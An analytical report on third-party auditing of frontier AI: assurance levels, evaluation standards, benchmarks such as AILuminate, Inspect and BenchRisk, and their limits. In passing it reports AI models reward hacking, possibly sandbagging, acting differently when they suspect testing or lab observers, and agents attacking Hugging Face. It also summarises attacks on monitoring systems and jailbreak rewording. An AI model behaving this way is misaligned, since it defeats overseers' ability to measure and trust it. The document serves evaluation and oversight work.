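These levels describe what the evaluator was given, while an assurance level describes how much confidence the conclusion deserves. A high level of access doesn't guarantee a high level of assurance, because an evaluator with white-box access but only three days to use it may learn very little. Evaluators often have to work that fast. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest assessments described in their paper last more than 20 working days.

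Developers have real reasons to limit access, so better wording alone won't end these disputes. One form of grey-box access lets the evaluator see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which makes some measurements more reliable. A malicious evaluator could use these probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage this risk with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

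The terms become more complicated when the evaluator works inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) divides the necessary agreement into access rights, security and information handling, independence and conflicts of interest, and legal protection for the evaluator. It suggests security measures including company-managed devices, session time limits, background checks and logs of everything the evaluator does. But a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the independence that makes the assessment valuable. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need. Even with a good standard, the two sides will therefore have to settle some questions during the work.

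AEF-1 seems to have changed little since its release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper on the private bodies that governments may license to verify AI developers, still cites Version 1 of the standard, as updated on 4 December 2025.

### Comparable guidance from developers and governments

AEF-1 leaves the evaluator to decide how to run the tests, and developers have written guidance on this. The most detailed example is OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026. Its starting point is that evaluators used to put a question to a chatbot and judge the answer, but current models work through long tasks with tools. The result therefore depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and lets it retry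 failed steps.

OpenAI wants evaluators to choose the harness according to the claim they are testing. An evaluator measuring the most a model can do should use the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably build. To compare two models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and give both models the same harness, or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. A test of safeguards should imitate the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question, within a stated budget.

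Parts of the playbook are specific enough for an outsider to follow. One rule is that if a model's score is still rising when the evaluator's budget runs out, the report should call the score a lower bound. OpenAI supports this rule with a test of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which performance improved by up to 59% when the model could process ten times as much text, and was still rising at the highest budget.

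The playbook also lists ways a score can mislead, which evaluators should check for every time in samples of the model's work. One is reward hacking, where the model earns credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and without these the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A model may also refuse to answer, know the answers from its training, fail because the task is broken, or underperform on purpose. Apollo looked for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.5 and found little evidence of it in the answers. However, in 52% of the samples, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its intentions were being tested.

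The playbook is more exact than AEF-1 about how to run a test, but an auditor could not work from it alone. It leaves open how to evaluate misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend. It covers individual tests, not the company that commissions them, and has no rules on payment or the right to publish. It also doesn't cover how to keep a powerful model contained during a test, which had become a problem at two of OpenAI's partners by August. OpenAI wants evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own software for AI agents, which is sensible because customers use the models that way. The playbook also offers Codex as a possible common harness for comparisons between developers, and a rival could fairly object to that.

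The two documents are most useful together. Under the playbook, a test that keeps a model from showing what it can do counts as a failed measurement, and AEF-1 gives the evaluator grounds to demand the access needed to avoid that failure. The playbook's advice on harnesses is of little use to an evaluator who has only a few days and cannot see the model's reasoning.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practice of the Forum's member companies. A company's own staff first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can support either stage by confirming the company's results, adding an independent method, or supplying expertise the company lacks. The report recommends this help "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when to use it. An auditor in Brundage and colleagues' sense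 could widen the inquiry when something looked wrong.

The Frontier Model Forum has also tried to turn company practice into a general standard. In 2025 NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, was preparing a draft standard on testing AI. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked for an appendix on the most advanced general-purpose models and pointed to its own four reports as a record of good practice. The companies know the most about testing these models, but an auditor using criteria copied from existing practice would rarely find that practice inadequate.

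The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the governments of nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has since changed its name and turned to the science of measurement. Its first joint guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), is intended to support third-party evaluators. UK AISI, the British institute, expects agreement among the members to make evaluations easier to compare.

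According to UK AISI, participants in the network's meeting left several questions open. They asked which measures evaluators should prioritize when money and time are short, how much evaluators could reveal about their methods without helping someone reproduce a dangerous capability, and how flexible a report template should be. Some pointed out that an evaluation does not always measure risk. For example, it may only record a model's score on a public benchmark.

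*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents. A test that imitates an ordinary user and one that imitates a skilled attacker can give very different results for the same model, so readers can't interpret a result without knowing which test was run. OpenAI gives similar advice on reporting, as do Brundage and colleagues. Because a developer, a government and would-be auditors recommend nearly the same contents for a report, a standard can probably specify them. They agree less on what an evaluator should do with a worrying result.

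### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

The METR review that Brundage and colleagues cite as an example of AAL-1 appeared on 28 October 2025 and covered Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR does not accept payment for its evaluation work, but it discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

Sabotage is hard to audit because no single test can show whether a model would sabotage its users. A model that intended to do so might behave well whenever it suspected a test. A developer therefore has to argue from several kinds of evidence, such as how the model behaves when it seems unaware of being watched, what sabotage it could achieve if it tried, and whether anyone would notice. Engineers call this kind of structured argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. The reviewer has to judge both the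 reasoning and the evidence.

A review at AAL-1 can test a developer's reasoning much better than its facts. The reviewer can notice that a conclusion does not follow, that the developer has ignored an alternative explanation, or that a crucial step rests on weak evidence. But if the developer states that its staff monitor a certain system, the reviewer mostly has to believe it. The reviewer's agreement therefore means that the case is sound if the developer's facts are correct. It also applies mainly to the systems under review, and becomes less reliable as the developer releases new ones.

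At AAL-2, the auditor is supposed to verify most or all of the safety case directly, which would take months for a subject like sabotage. In an AAL-2 audit of the same subject, METR would have rerun a sample of Anthropic's tests, searched the models for sandbagging and checked that the models it examined were the ones in use. It would have read records of past incidents and of how Anthropic reached its decisions, and asked staff in the safety, security, policy and product departments whether practice matched the report. If the argument relied on monitoring, METR would have tried to evade the monitoring.

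METR has since done some of this work. On 12 March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks later it published the results of attacks on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In May it reviewed the section on AI systems doing AI research in a broader Anthropic risk report. The attacks on the monitoring systems resemble the adversarial testing that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, and they targeted internal systems that an audit of the public product would miss.

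The arrangement that Anthropic announced in October 2026 is harder to place on the scale. The six METR researchers' access to staff and internal tools in some respects goes beyond AAL-2 and towards AAL-3. However, they cannot see the details of how Anthropic builds its models, while AAL-2 already includes samples of training logs and some of the training data. The published levels contain no rule for an auditor who ranks high on one kind of access and low on another. METR could accurately report that it had reached AAL-2 in some respects and not in others, but that would defeat much of the purpose of a four-step scale, which is to give outsiders a short answer.

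A better scale might rate access to staff, access to models, time and independence separately, much as Charnock and colleagues separate the elements of access. Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions of the levels preliminary sketches, and think that policy research on the design of a future oversight body should specify them more rigorously. There is little sign yet that others have adopted the levels. In its playbook, published four months later, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain what kind of claim they are testing but does not use the scale.

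### The missing pass mark

The levels and AEF-1 specify effort, access and honesty about both, but not what a developer has to achieve. Brundage and colleagues observe that an auditor can conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A customer who sees "AAL-2" on a company's website would learn how thorough the audit was, but would have to read the report for its findings.

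Suppose that two auditors examine the same developer at AAL-2. Both find that a new model gives substantial help with biology, and that the filter on the public version stops 97 of every 100 dangerous requests. They could still disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate, because they have no criterion for how many dangerous requests a developer may let through. Brundage and colleagues accept that such criteria are missing, and leave companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies to develop them.

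In the meantime auditors can fall back on the developer's own safety policy, but it is a poor substitute. Many of these policies define their limits with words like "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable criteria. A developer with a vague policy also passes more easily than one that has made precise promises. The law adds little, because existing rules mostly require a company to have a policy and set few requirements for its content, according to Brundage and colleagues.

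Some practitioners think that procedure is not the main difficulty. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* points to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements on subjects other than past financial accounts. The standard already separates the party responsible for the thing under examination, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work and the practitioner who gives the conclusion. According to BABL AI, the field lacks the right content to put into this structure. The company works in AI assurance and has an interest in the view that the profession is nearly ready. But its argument fits the documents, since the assurance levels and AEF-1 adapt procedures from other industries, and the parts that would be new to AI are still missing.

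Brundage and colleagues reply that detailed criteria could do harm if introduced too early. Companies that know exactly what an auditor will measure may improve the measurement without reducing the risk, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Traditional standards also take years to revise, while AI systems change within months. They therefore want audits to have lasting goals and methods that change as the systems do. The goals would be general statements of what an audit should achieve, modeled on the PCAOB's rules on the responsibilities of financial auditors.

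The reply is convincing about methods. A testing standard written for chatbots that answer one question at a time would already have been out of date when OpenAI wrote its playbook. NIST made the same judgement when it planned its draft standard. Testing methods were changing so much that it did not expect to prescribe particular ones or specify technical aspects in detail, so it proposed a general framework to help people design their own approach.

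It is less convincing about pass marks. The PCAOB can keep its rules for auditors general because detailed accounting rules already exist, and AI risk has no equivalent. A goal such as keeping the chance of catastrophic misuse low is durable, but our two auditors could both accept it and still disagree about the filter. Brundage and colleagues mention, without committing to them, proposals that governments set the acceptable level of risk in certain domains and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. That would at least give the decision to people the public can vote out, instead of leaving it to each auditor.

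Two of the smaller proposals would help in the meantime. The first is for auditors to pre-register evaluations, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, by writing down the questions, the measurements and the standard for success before seeing any results. Other auditors might choose a different standard, but the first auditor could no longer adjust it to suit the client. The second is for auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. This is a clear pass mark, one of the few in the framework.

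Experiments are needed to show whether people who did not write a standard can apply it. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit. In January 2026 these were proposals for funders and a future oversight body.

Some researchers outside frontier AI have begun to test whether such documents can be used. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that few existing resources give actionable guidance on the whole process from design to deployment, or offer evidence that they are usable or effective in practice. They wrote their own framework at Carnegie Mellon University and ran early tests of a prototype. Nobody appears to have done the same with the assurance levels. A useful trial would give two teams that had not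 helped write the levels the same access to one developer, then compare their reports.

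## Benchmarks and test tools that other evaluators run

Auditors with good criteria and full access would still need tools to measure a model. If each team built its own, audits would be slow, expensive and hard to compare. The second premise of AVERI's approach is that a test built by one team gives meaningful results when another team runs it on another company's model.

Most shared tests are benchmarks. A benchmark combines a fixed set of tasks, a rule for scoring the answers and a procedure for running the test, including how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use. If these stay the same, two auditors who test the same model should get about the same score, and readers can compare models. A benchmark for audits also needs a private set of questions, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model on them, and a high score may then show only that the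 model remembers the answers.

### AILuminate and its grades

AILuminate, the benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, is the closest thing AI has to a finished audit tool. It measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a prompt that invites one. The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Five concern physical harm, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Another five concern other kinds of harm, such as fraud and other non-violent crime, hate and defamation. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, matter only in some products.

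Each category has a written standard that separates acceptable answers from violations. For example, a chatbot may explain what money laundering is but may not help someone do it. Some rules are cruder. Medical, legal and financial advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is right.

Three outside companies wrote the main set of prompts. The English version has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 for the official test, with 1,000 per category in each set. Half imitate a naive user who asks outright, and the rest someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set and supplies the rest on request. It keeps the official set secret and holds more prompts in reserve.

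A group of AI models scores the answers, because people could not read so many quickly or consistently. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers labelled by human raters, using the majority label from three raters for each answer. It does not reveal which models it uses or how it combines their scores. A developer that had the scorer could use it to block every answer that failed and get a perfect result for its chatbot without making the underlying model safer.

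The score is the percentage of answers that violate the standard. To grade it, MLCommons takes the two safest open systems it has tested with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as a reference. Suppose the reference is 2%, or 240 violations in 12,000 answers. A system with 120 violations or fewer would be "Very Good", one with 121 to 359 "Good", one with 360 to 719 "Fair", and one with 720 or more "Poor". "Excellent" requires no more than 0.1%, or 12 violations, whatever the reference. No system had come near that when Ghosh and colleagues wrote.

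AILuminate's "Good" grade is a pass mark, which the assurance levels and AEF-1 lack. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot, "given the present state of the art". But the grade compares chatbots with one another, and the method guarantees that at least two small open systems always earn "Good" or better, even if all chatbots are worse than the public would tolerate.

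A developer can start by running a small demonstration test, or the practice prompts with a publicly available scorer, on its own machines. It can then take an online practice test that uses the secret scorer and about half as many prompts as the full benchmark, but it may not publish that result under MLCommons' name. For an official grade, it must ask MLCommons to set up a run with all the hidden prompts. The developer hands over no code and receives a grade report that doesn't list the prompts its system failed. The grade applies to one version of the benchmark and one fixed configuration of the chatbot. Even a new system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot gets before any user types, makes it a different system. MLCommons checks compliance by technical means and by asking developers for periodic declarations, and it can ban a system permanently.

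An independent auditor can therefore run the practice versions of AILuminate but needs MLCommons to run the official test, because its questions are secret. An auditor who cites an official grade relies on MLCommons' work much as a customer would.

The grade is based only on single questions and answers, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert attacker who adapted to a particular model would get many more harmful answers out of it. Because they tuned the scorer to avoid missing harmful answers, it flags many harmless ones, and the resulting margin of error can span more than one grade. MLCommons acknowledges that a chatbot that refused everything would pass.

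Another limit of MLCommons' benchmark is that it measures how often a model gives a forbidden answer, not how much damage the answer could do. An auditor of a frontier developer would need to know both. A small model can therefore get a better grade than a much more capable one. In the English results for version 1.0 on MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b was graded "Very Good" and OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o was graded "Good".

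Coverage also depends on providers' consent. Another MLCommons results page lists systems from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia that qualified but were left out because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Nvidia's absence is awkward because the person named first on the AILuminate paper works there.

### Inspect

AILuminate includes the questions, the scorer and the final grade. Inspect, by contrast, is free software from Britain's AI Security Institute for building and running tests of language models. The institute uses it for many of its own evaluations of frontier systems.

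A test in Inspect has a dataset of cases, one or more "solvers" that put each case to the model, and a scorer that marks the result. A solver might ask a question or let the model use tools over a long series of steps. The scorer might look for an exact answer or ask another model to judge. Other people can supply new methods as separate software packages, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation. The licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the software, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. Inspect's library has grown to more than 100 ready-made tests, according to Socket's *inspect-ai*, a software listing. UK AISI says the library includes most of the benchmarks that frontier developers commonly report, and presents it as an early step towards shared standards of measurement.

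A second team of auditors can run the first team's script on another model the same afternoon and read a log of what happened. It spends almost no time rebuilding what the first team built. This is the strongest support for the premise that many teams can run a test built once.

Running the same questions in Inspect does not make two teams' results comparable if the teams choose different limits on attempts, different tools or different models as judge. UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the international network's guidance for third-party evaluators, under which those who want comparable results should attend to these choices. In 2026 the institute also released an engineering playbook, which *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes as capturing the methods and practices the institute's staff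 developed while evaluating frontier systems. Users probably could not learn these from the software alone.

### BenchRisk, a benchmark for benchmarks

Auditors with many ready-made tests to choose from must decide which ones to trust. BenchRisk, which AVERI's Sean McGregor developed with colleagues elsewhere, is an attempt to turn that decision into a procedure. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the public documentation of 26 benchmarks to list 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision and 196 precautions that benchmark developers could take.

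They sorted the failures into five groups. Correctness failures bias the score, and consistency failures make it vary too much by chance. Comprehensiveness failures are gaps between the questions and what the benchmark claims to cover. Intelligibility failures keep users from understanding the result, and longevity failures make the benchmark less reliable over time.

The scoring follows ordinary risk management, where risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. One failure on the list is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like and keep adjusting a model until its score improves. McGregor and colleagues give this a severity of 0.8, where 1 would make the benchmark useless. They assume at first that every failure will happen, so the likelihood is 1 and the risk is 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, which in their judgement cuts the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3. The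 risk falls to 0.24, and AILuminate earns the difference of 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure. Two precautions that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter. The points in each group are then scaled from 0, if the benchmark has reduced none of the known risk, to 100, if it has removed all of it.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
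|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 |

Only AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored above 28 out of 100 on longevity, and six benchmarks scored zero. McGregor and colleagues blame the benchmark developers' aims more than poor design. Academics publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, and conferences encourage them to do so. This is good scientific practice, but it ruins a test for auditors. Comprehensiveness was also weak, because nobody can write questions that cover everything a general-purpose model might do. Sixteen of the benchmarks included nothing to counter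 the criticism that they defined their task too broadly.

The scores warrant caution, partly because experts judged the severities and the value of each precaution rather than measuring them. When five authors separately scored one benchmark, they agreed unanimously on 117 of the 196 precautions. Their overall agreement was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements came from reviewers' mistakes or from questions that called for a subjective answer. McGregor and colleagues tried to check whether benchmarks with high longevity scores lasted longer, but they had only seven suitable cases and drew no conclusion.

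McGregor is also an author of AILuminate, which scored highest, and the BenchRisk paper discloses this. AILuminate's team had already worked through the precautions in an early version of the BenchRisk questionnaire for its technical report, so the high score is unsurprising. Of the 26 benchmarks, only two others share an author with BenchRisk, and both scored much lower. BBQ, a test for social bias, averaged 49, and AILuminate's predecessor averaged 41.

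BenchRisk's procedure would have to change in two ways before auditors could use it on a developer's confidential tests, as Brundage hopes. First, McGregor and colleagues accept a benchmark author's word that a precaution is in place and do not plan to ask for evidence, whereas an auditor would have to inspect the records. Second, several of the precautions for longevity involve keeping the test away from the model's developer, which a company cannot do with its own test. The nearest equivalent is a barrier between the staff who write tests and the staff who train models, and the auditor would need interviews, not only a checklist, to find out whether that barrier holds in practice.

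### Set-ups, faults and short lives

Recent results from well-known benchmarks show how much can go wrong even when the people who design them are competent and careful. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the foundation gives to every developer's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

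Both scores are accurate. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison with other companies' models, and the foundation treats it that way. The adapted harness probably better shows what a customer using OpenAI's features could achieve. An auditor who reported only one score would mislead some readers, since the two differ by 37 points even though the benchmark's questions and scoring rule are fixed.

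FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. When Epoch launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the level saturated about 14 months after launch. The two percentages come from slightly different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

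SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its tasks, the 27.6% that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty checks made models look worse than they were, and the leaked problems made them look better. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because the benchmark tested its own models, but Epoch independently rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

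Faults like these are more dangerous in a safety test than in a ranking of coding ability. If a test of hacking skill rejects successful attacks, the auditor will underestimate how dangerous the model is. Tests of dangerous abilities are most useful while models fail them, because a low score supports the claim that a model cannot do much harm. Once a test is saturated and every new model passes it, the auditor needs a harder one to rule out dangerous abilities.

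Neither FrontierMath nor SWE-bench Verified was among the 26 benchmarks that McGregor and colleagues scored, so nobody knows whether BenchRisk would have flagged their faults. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't have helped much, because outsiders can't find broken questions they can't see, and a benchmark's own authors may be the last people to notice them.

Organizations that compile composite scores already replace tests routinely. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the fourth edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and the second edition of CritPt. It uses only the hardest 40 of CritPt's 70 problems.

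### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. When an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data by accident. AILuminate relies on reserve prompts, on watching for signs that models do better on old prompts than on new ones, and on rules against contamination, which work only if developers follow them.

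Keeping a test private slows contamination but cannot stop models from improving. ARC-AGI-Private had the second-best longevity score in BenchRisk, and models made little progress on it between its release in 2019 and mid-2024. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation had reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 97.5% on the first generation of ARC puzzles.

A private test question can also fail if the model recognises it as a test. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory, the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned longer and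 more critically. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer do so, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

This is a bigger problem for a shared test than for an improvised one. A useful benchmark needs thousands of similar, artificial questions that stay the same from one model to the next, and this uniformity probably makes it easier for models to recognise as a test. Replacing the questions with new ones of the same type would fix contamination but not this problem.

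Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reviewing random samples of ordinary use doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. An auditor with enough access should sample ordinary use and also test for problems that haven't happened yet. But sampling ordinary use requires the developer's records of its customers' conversations, which no standard-setter can package and distribute.

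### From the test to ordinary use

Even if a test is sound, its prompts are private and the model does not recognise it as a test, it measures only how the model behaves under the test's conditions. MLCommons commissioned three companies to write the prompts for its AILuminate benchmark because it could not use real requests from malicious users. According to the benchmark's results page, a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

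In a small study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that reworded harmful requests step by step based on a model's responses. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Attacks that worked on one model often failed on another, so a fixed list would have missed much of the danger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a similar pattern on AILuminate, where several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model became less safe when testers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards.

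Test results are harder to generalize when the system being tested is more complex. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on evaluation and a co-author of BenchRisk, told NPR that moving from a model to a complete system, and then to several AI systems working together, adds sources of variation to the results at each step. "It's a mess," she said. Conrad Stosz of Transluce nonetheless considers evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks they have produced fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Conclusions that broad tend to come from many different tests with consistent results, because a single benchmark score rarely supports them.

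### What each auditor still has to do

The second premise is about half true. Tests are easy to share, and an auditor can install Inspect, pick a ready-made evaluation and get a score, paying only for computing power. But deciding whether the score is relevant to the developer's claim takes a lot of work, and each auditor has to repeat it for each audit.

Suppose a developer claims that its public chatbot will not help people commit fraud, and offers a "Very Good" grade from AILuminate as evidence. The auditor must check that the tested configuration is the one on sale and that the grade comes from the current version of the benchmark. The auditor must also consider whether a fraudster would keep trying after a refusal, since the test stops after one, and whether the margin of error extends into a lower grade. A claim about a different risk would raise different questions. France's AI evaluation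 institute, INESIA, suggests that evaluators with limited resources first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. This advice is useful because the answers depend on the case, so the auditor has to work them out and cannot leave that to the test-writer. Whether enough people can do this work well is a separate problem.

Tests also need upkeep after they are released. Someone has to write new questions as old ones leak, correct faulty questions, make harder versions and withdraw old versions. MLCommons already forbids developers to present results from superseded versions as evidence of safety. BenchRisk needs similar upkeep, because its published list of failures leaves out those specific to tests that use simulated environments. Such environments are common in tests of AI agents, which now cause much of the concern.

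That work costs far more than revising a document. AILuminate's first release needed three companies to write the main prompts and two more to label answers, in addition to volunteers and MLCommons' own contractors. AVERI's fundraising goal at its launch would have paid for 14 staff to cover standards, software, pilots and policy. To maintain a set of confidential tests for biology, hacking and sabotage, AVERI would need much more money or a partner.

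MLCommons seems to be moving in the other direction, from writing tests to offering them as a service. In February it announced a programme, with KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm among the backers, that would let developers run its private tests during development and then take an official one (MLCommons, 2026). The programme would also condense the results into a risk label for buyers and other non-specialists. Such a service could support the constant updating that a good test needs. It would also move MLCommons away from setting standards and leaving the judging to others, and closer to regularly judging the products of its own members, including Google and Microsoft.

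## Whether a body can write good standards without auditing

MLCommons is moving towards judging products with its own tests, which AVERI has mostly ruled out doing itself. The third premise is that AVERI loses little by ruling this out, because people who rarely audit can still write good rules for those who do. The usual reasons for separating standard-setting from auditing are sensible, but none is decisive.

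### The case for separation

A body that audits under its own rules judges its own work. If it clears a developer whose model then helps someone attack a hospital, either the auditors were careless or the standard overlooked that kind of attack, and an organisation responsible for both will prefer whichever explanation harms it less. But a standard-setter that never audits can blame the auditors just as easily. The better remedy is a third body that checks the auditors. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, quoted in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, wants accreditors to oversee the audit firms and make sure they all follow the rules. AVERI plans to put informal pressure on auditors itself, so it may one day have to judge audits that followed its own standard.

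Audit firms may also hesitate to adopt rules from a competitor that could revise them to suit its own staff. Yet the British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes Britain's national standards, has long sold certification too. In October 2026 it launched three AI assessment schemes, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One tests finished applications such as chatbots, another assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular product, and the third covers biometric systems that EU law treats as high-risk. BSI bases the risk scheme on a NIST framework and an international standard, so it doesn't assess clients against rules that it alone controls.

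A standard-setter that depends on audit fees has a reason to write rules its clients can pass. But an organisation can audit without charging the company it examines. METR does this, and Brundage said AVERI took no payment for its own pilot, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of research on AI oversight. A body that never audits can still depend on developers for donations, free use of models or membership.

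The most practical reason to write standards without auditing is that a written standard can cover more developers and subjects than an audit team can. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pilot in which outside auditors would meet a developer's staff and rate the results topic by topic. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time. The 14 staff AVERI was raising money for, at about 1,800 hours each, could do 25 such audits a year if they did nothing else, which would cover the leading developers on one narrow subject.

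But a single audit can influence other companies too. METR's first assessment inside Anthropic, in March 2026, involved one researcher for three weeks. By September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host evaluators with access like that of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the AI Evaluator Forum has also endorsed such assessments and set out minimum conditions for them. The attack on Hugging Face in July, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, probably did more than METR's assessment to bring this about, but METR had already shown that the arrangement could work.

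### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) both wrote safety standards and tested products against them for more than a century. The engineer William Henry Merrill founded it in Chicago in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who were losing money on fires caused by faulty electrical equipment. UL began by testing products and published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903. Its standards writers worked alongside engineers who saw which requirements manufacturers misread and which let dangerous products through.

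In 1988 OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, created a scheme to recognise competent private laboratories, and UL competitors such as Intertek now certify products to UL's standards. They had little choice, because buyers and regulators already expected those standards. AVERI has no comparable influence over the firms it hopes to recruit.

UL separated testing from standards writing in stages. In 2012 it moved its testing business into a for-profit company owned by the non-profit. In 2022 it reorganised into three separately named organisations. UL Solutions tests and certifies for money, UL Standards & Engagement writes standards as a non-profit, and UL Research Institutes, also a non-profit, does safety research. The change clarified which organisation did what, and it suited a testing company that would gain outside shareholders when it listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024.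 There is no sign that bad standards or biased tests forced the split.

The separation is also incomplete. UL Standards & Engagement kept a controlling stake in UL Solutions, so the standard-setter still gains when the testing business does well. Engineers from UL Solutions can sit on the committees that vote on standards, alongside manufacturers, officials and rival laboratories. UL's history is therefore weak evidence that a new body can write good standards without testing. Its standard-writers had more than a century of shared experience to draw on when they separated from the testers, with whom they still work.

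### What evaluators learned by doing the work

METR's change of method in 2026 shows what evaluators learn on the job. Until then, it had mostly tested models from outside, by sending them tasks and studying the answers. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not whether a developer would notice its own AI agents misbehaving, because that depends on monitoring software and staff the tester never sees. So a METR researcher went into Anthropic, attacked some of the systems that monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

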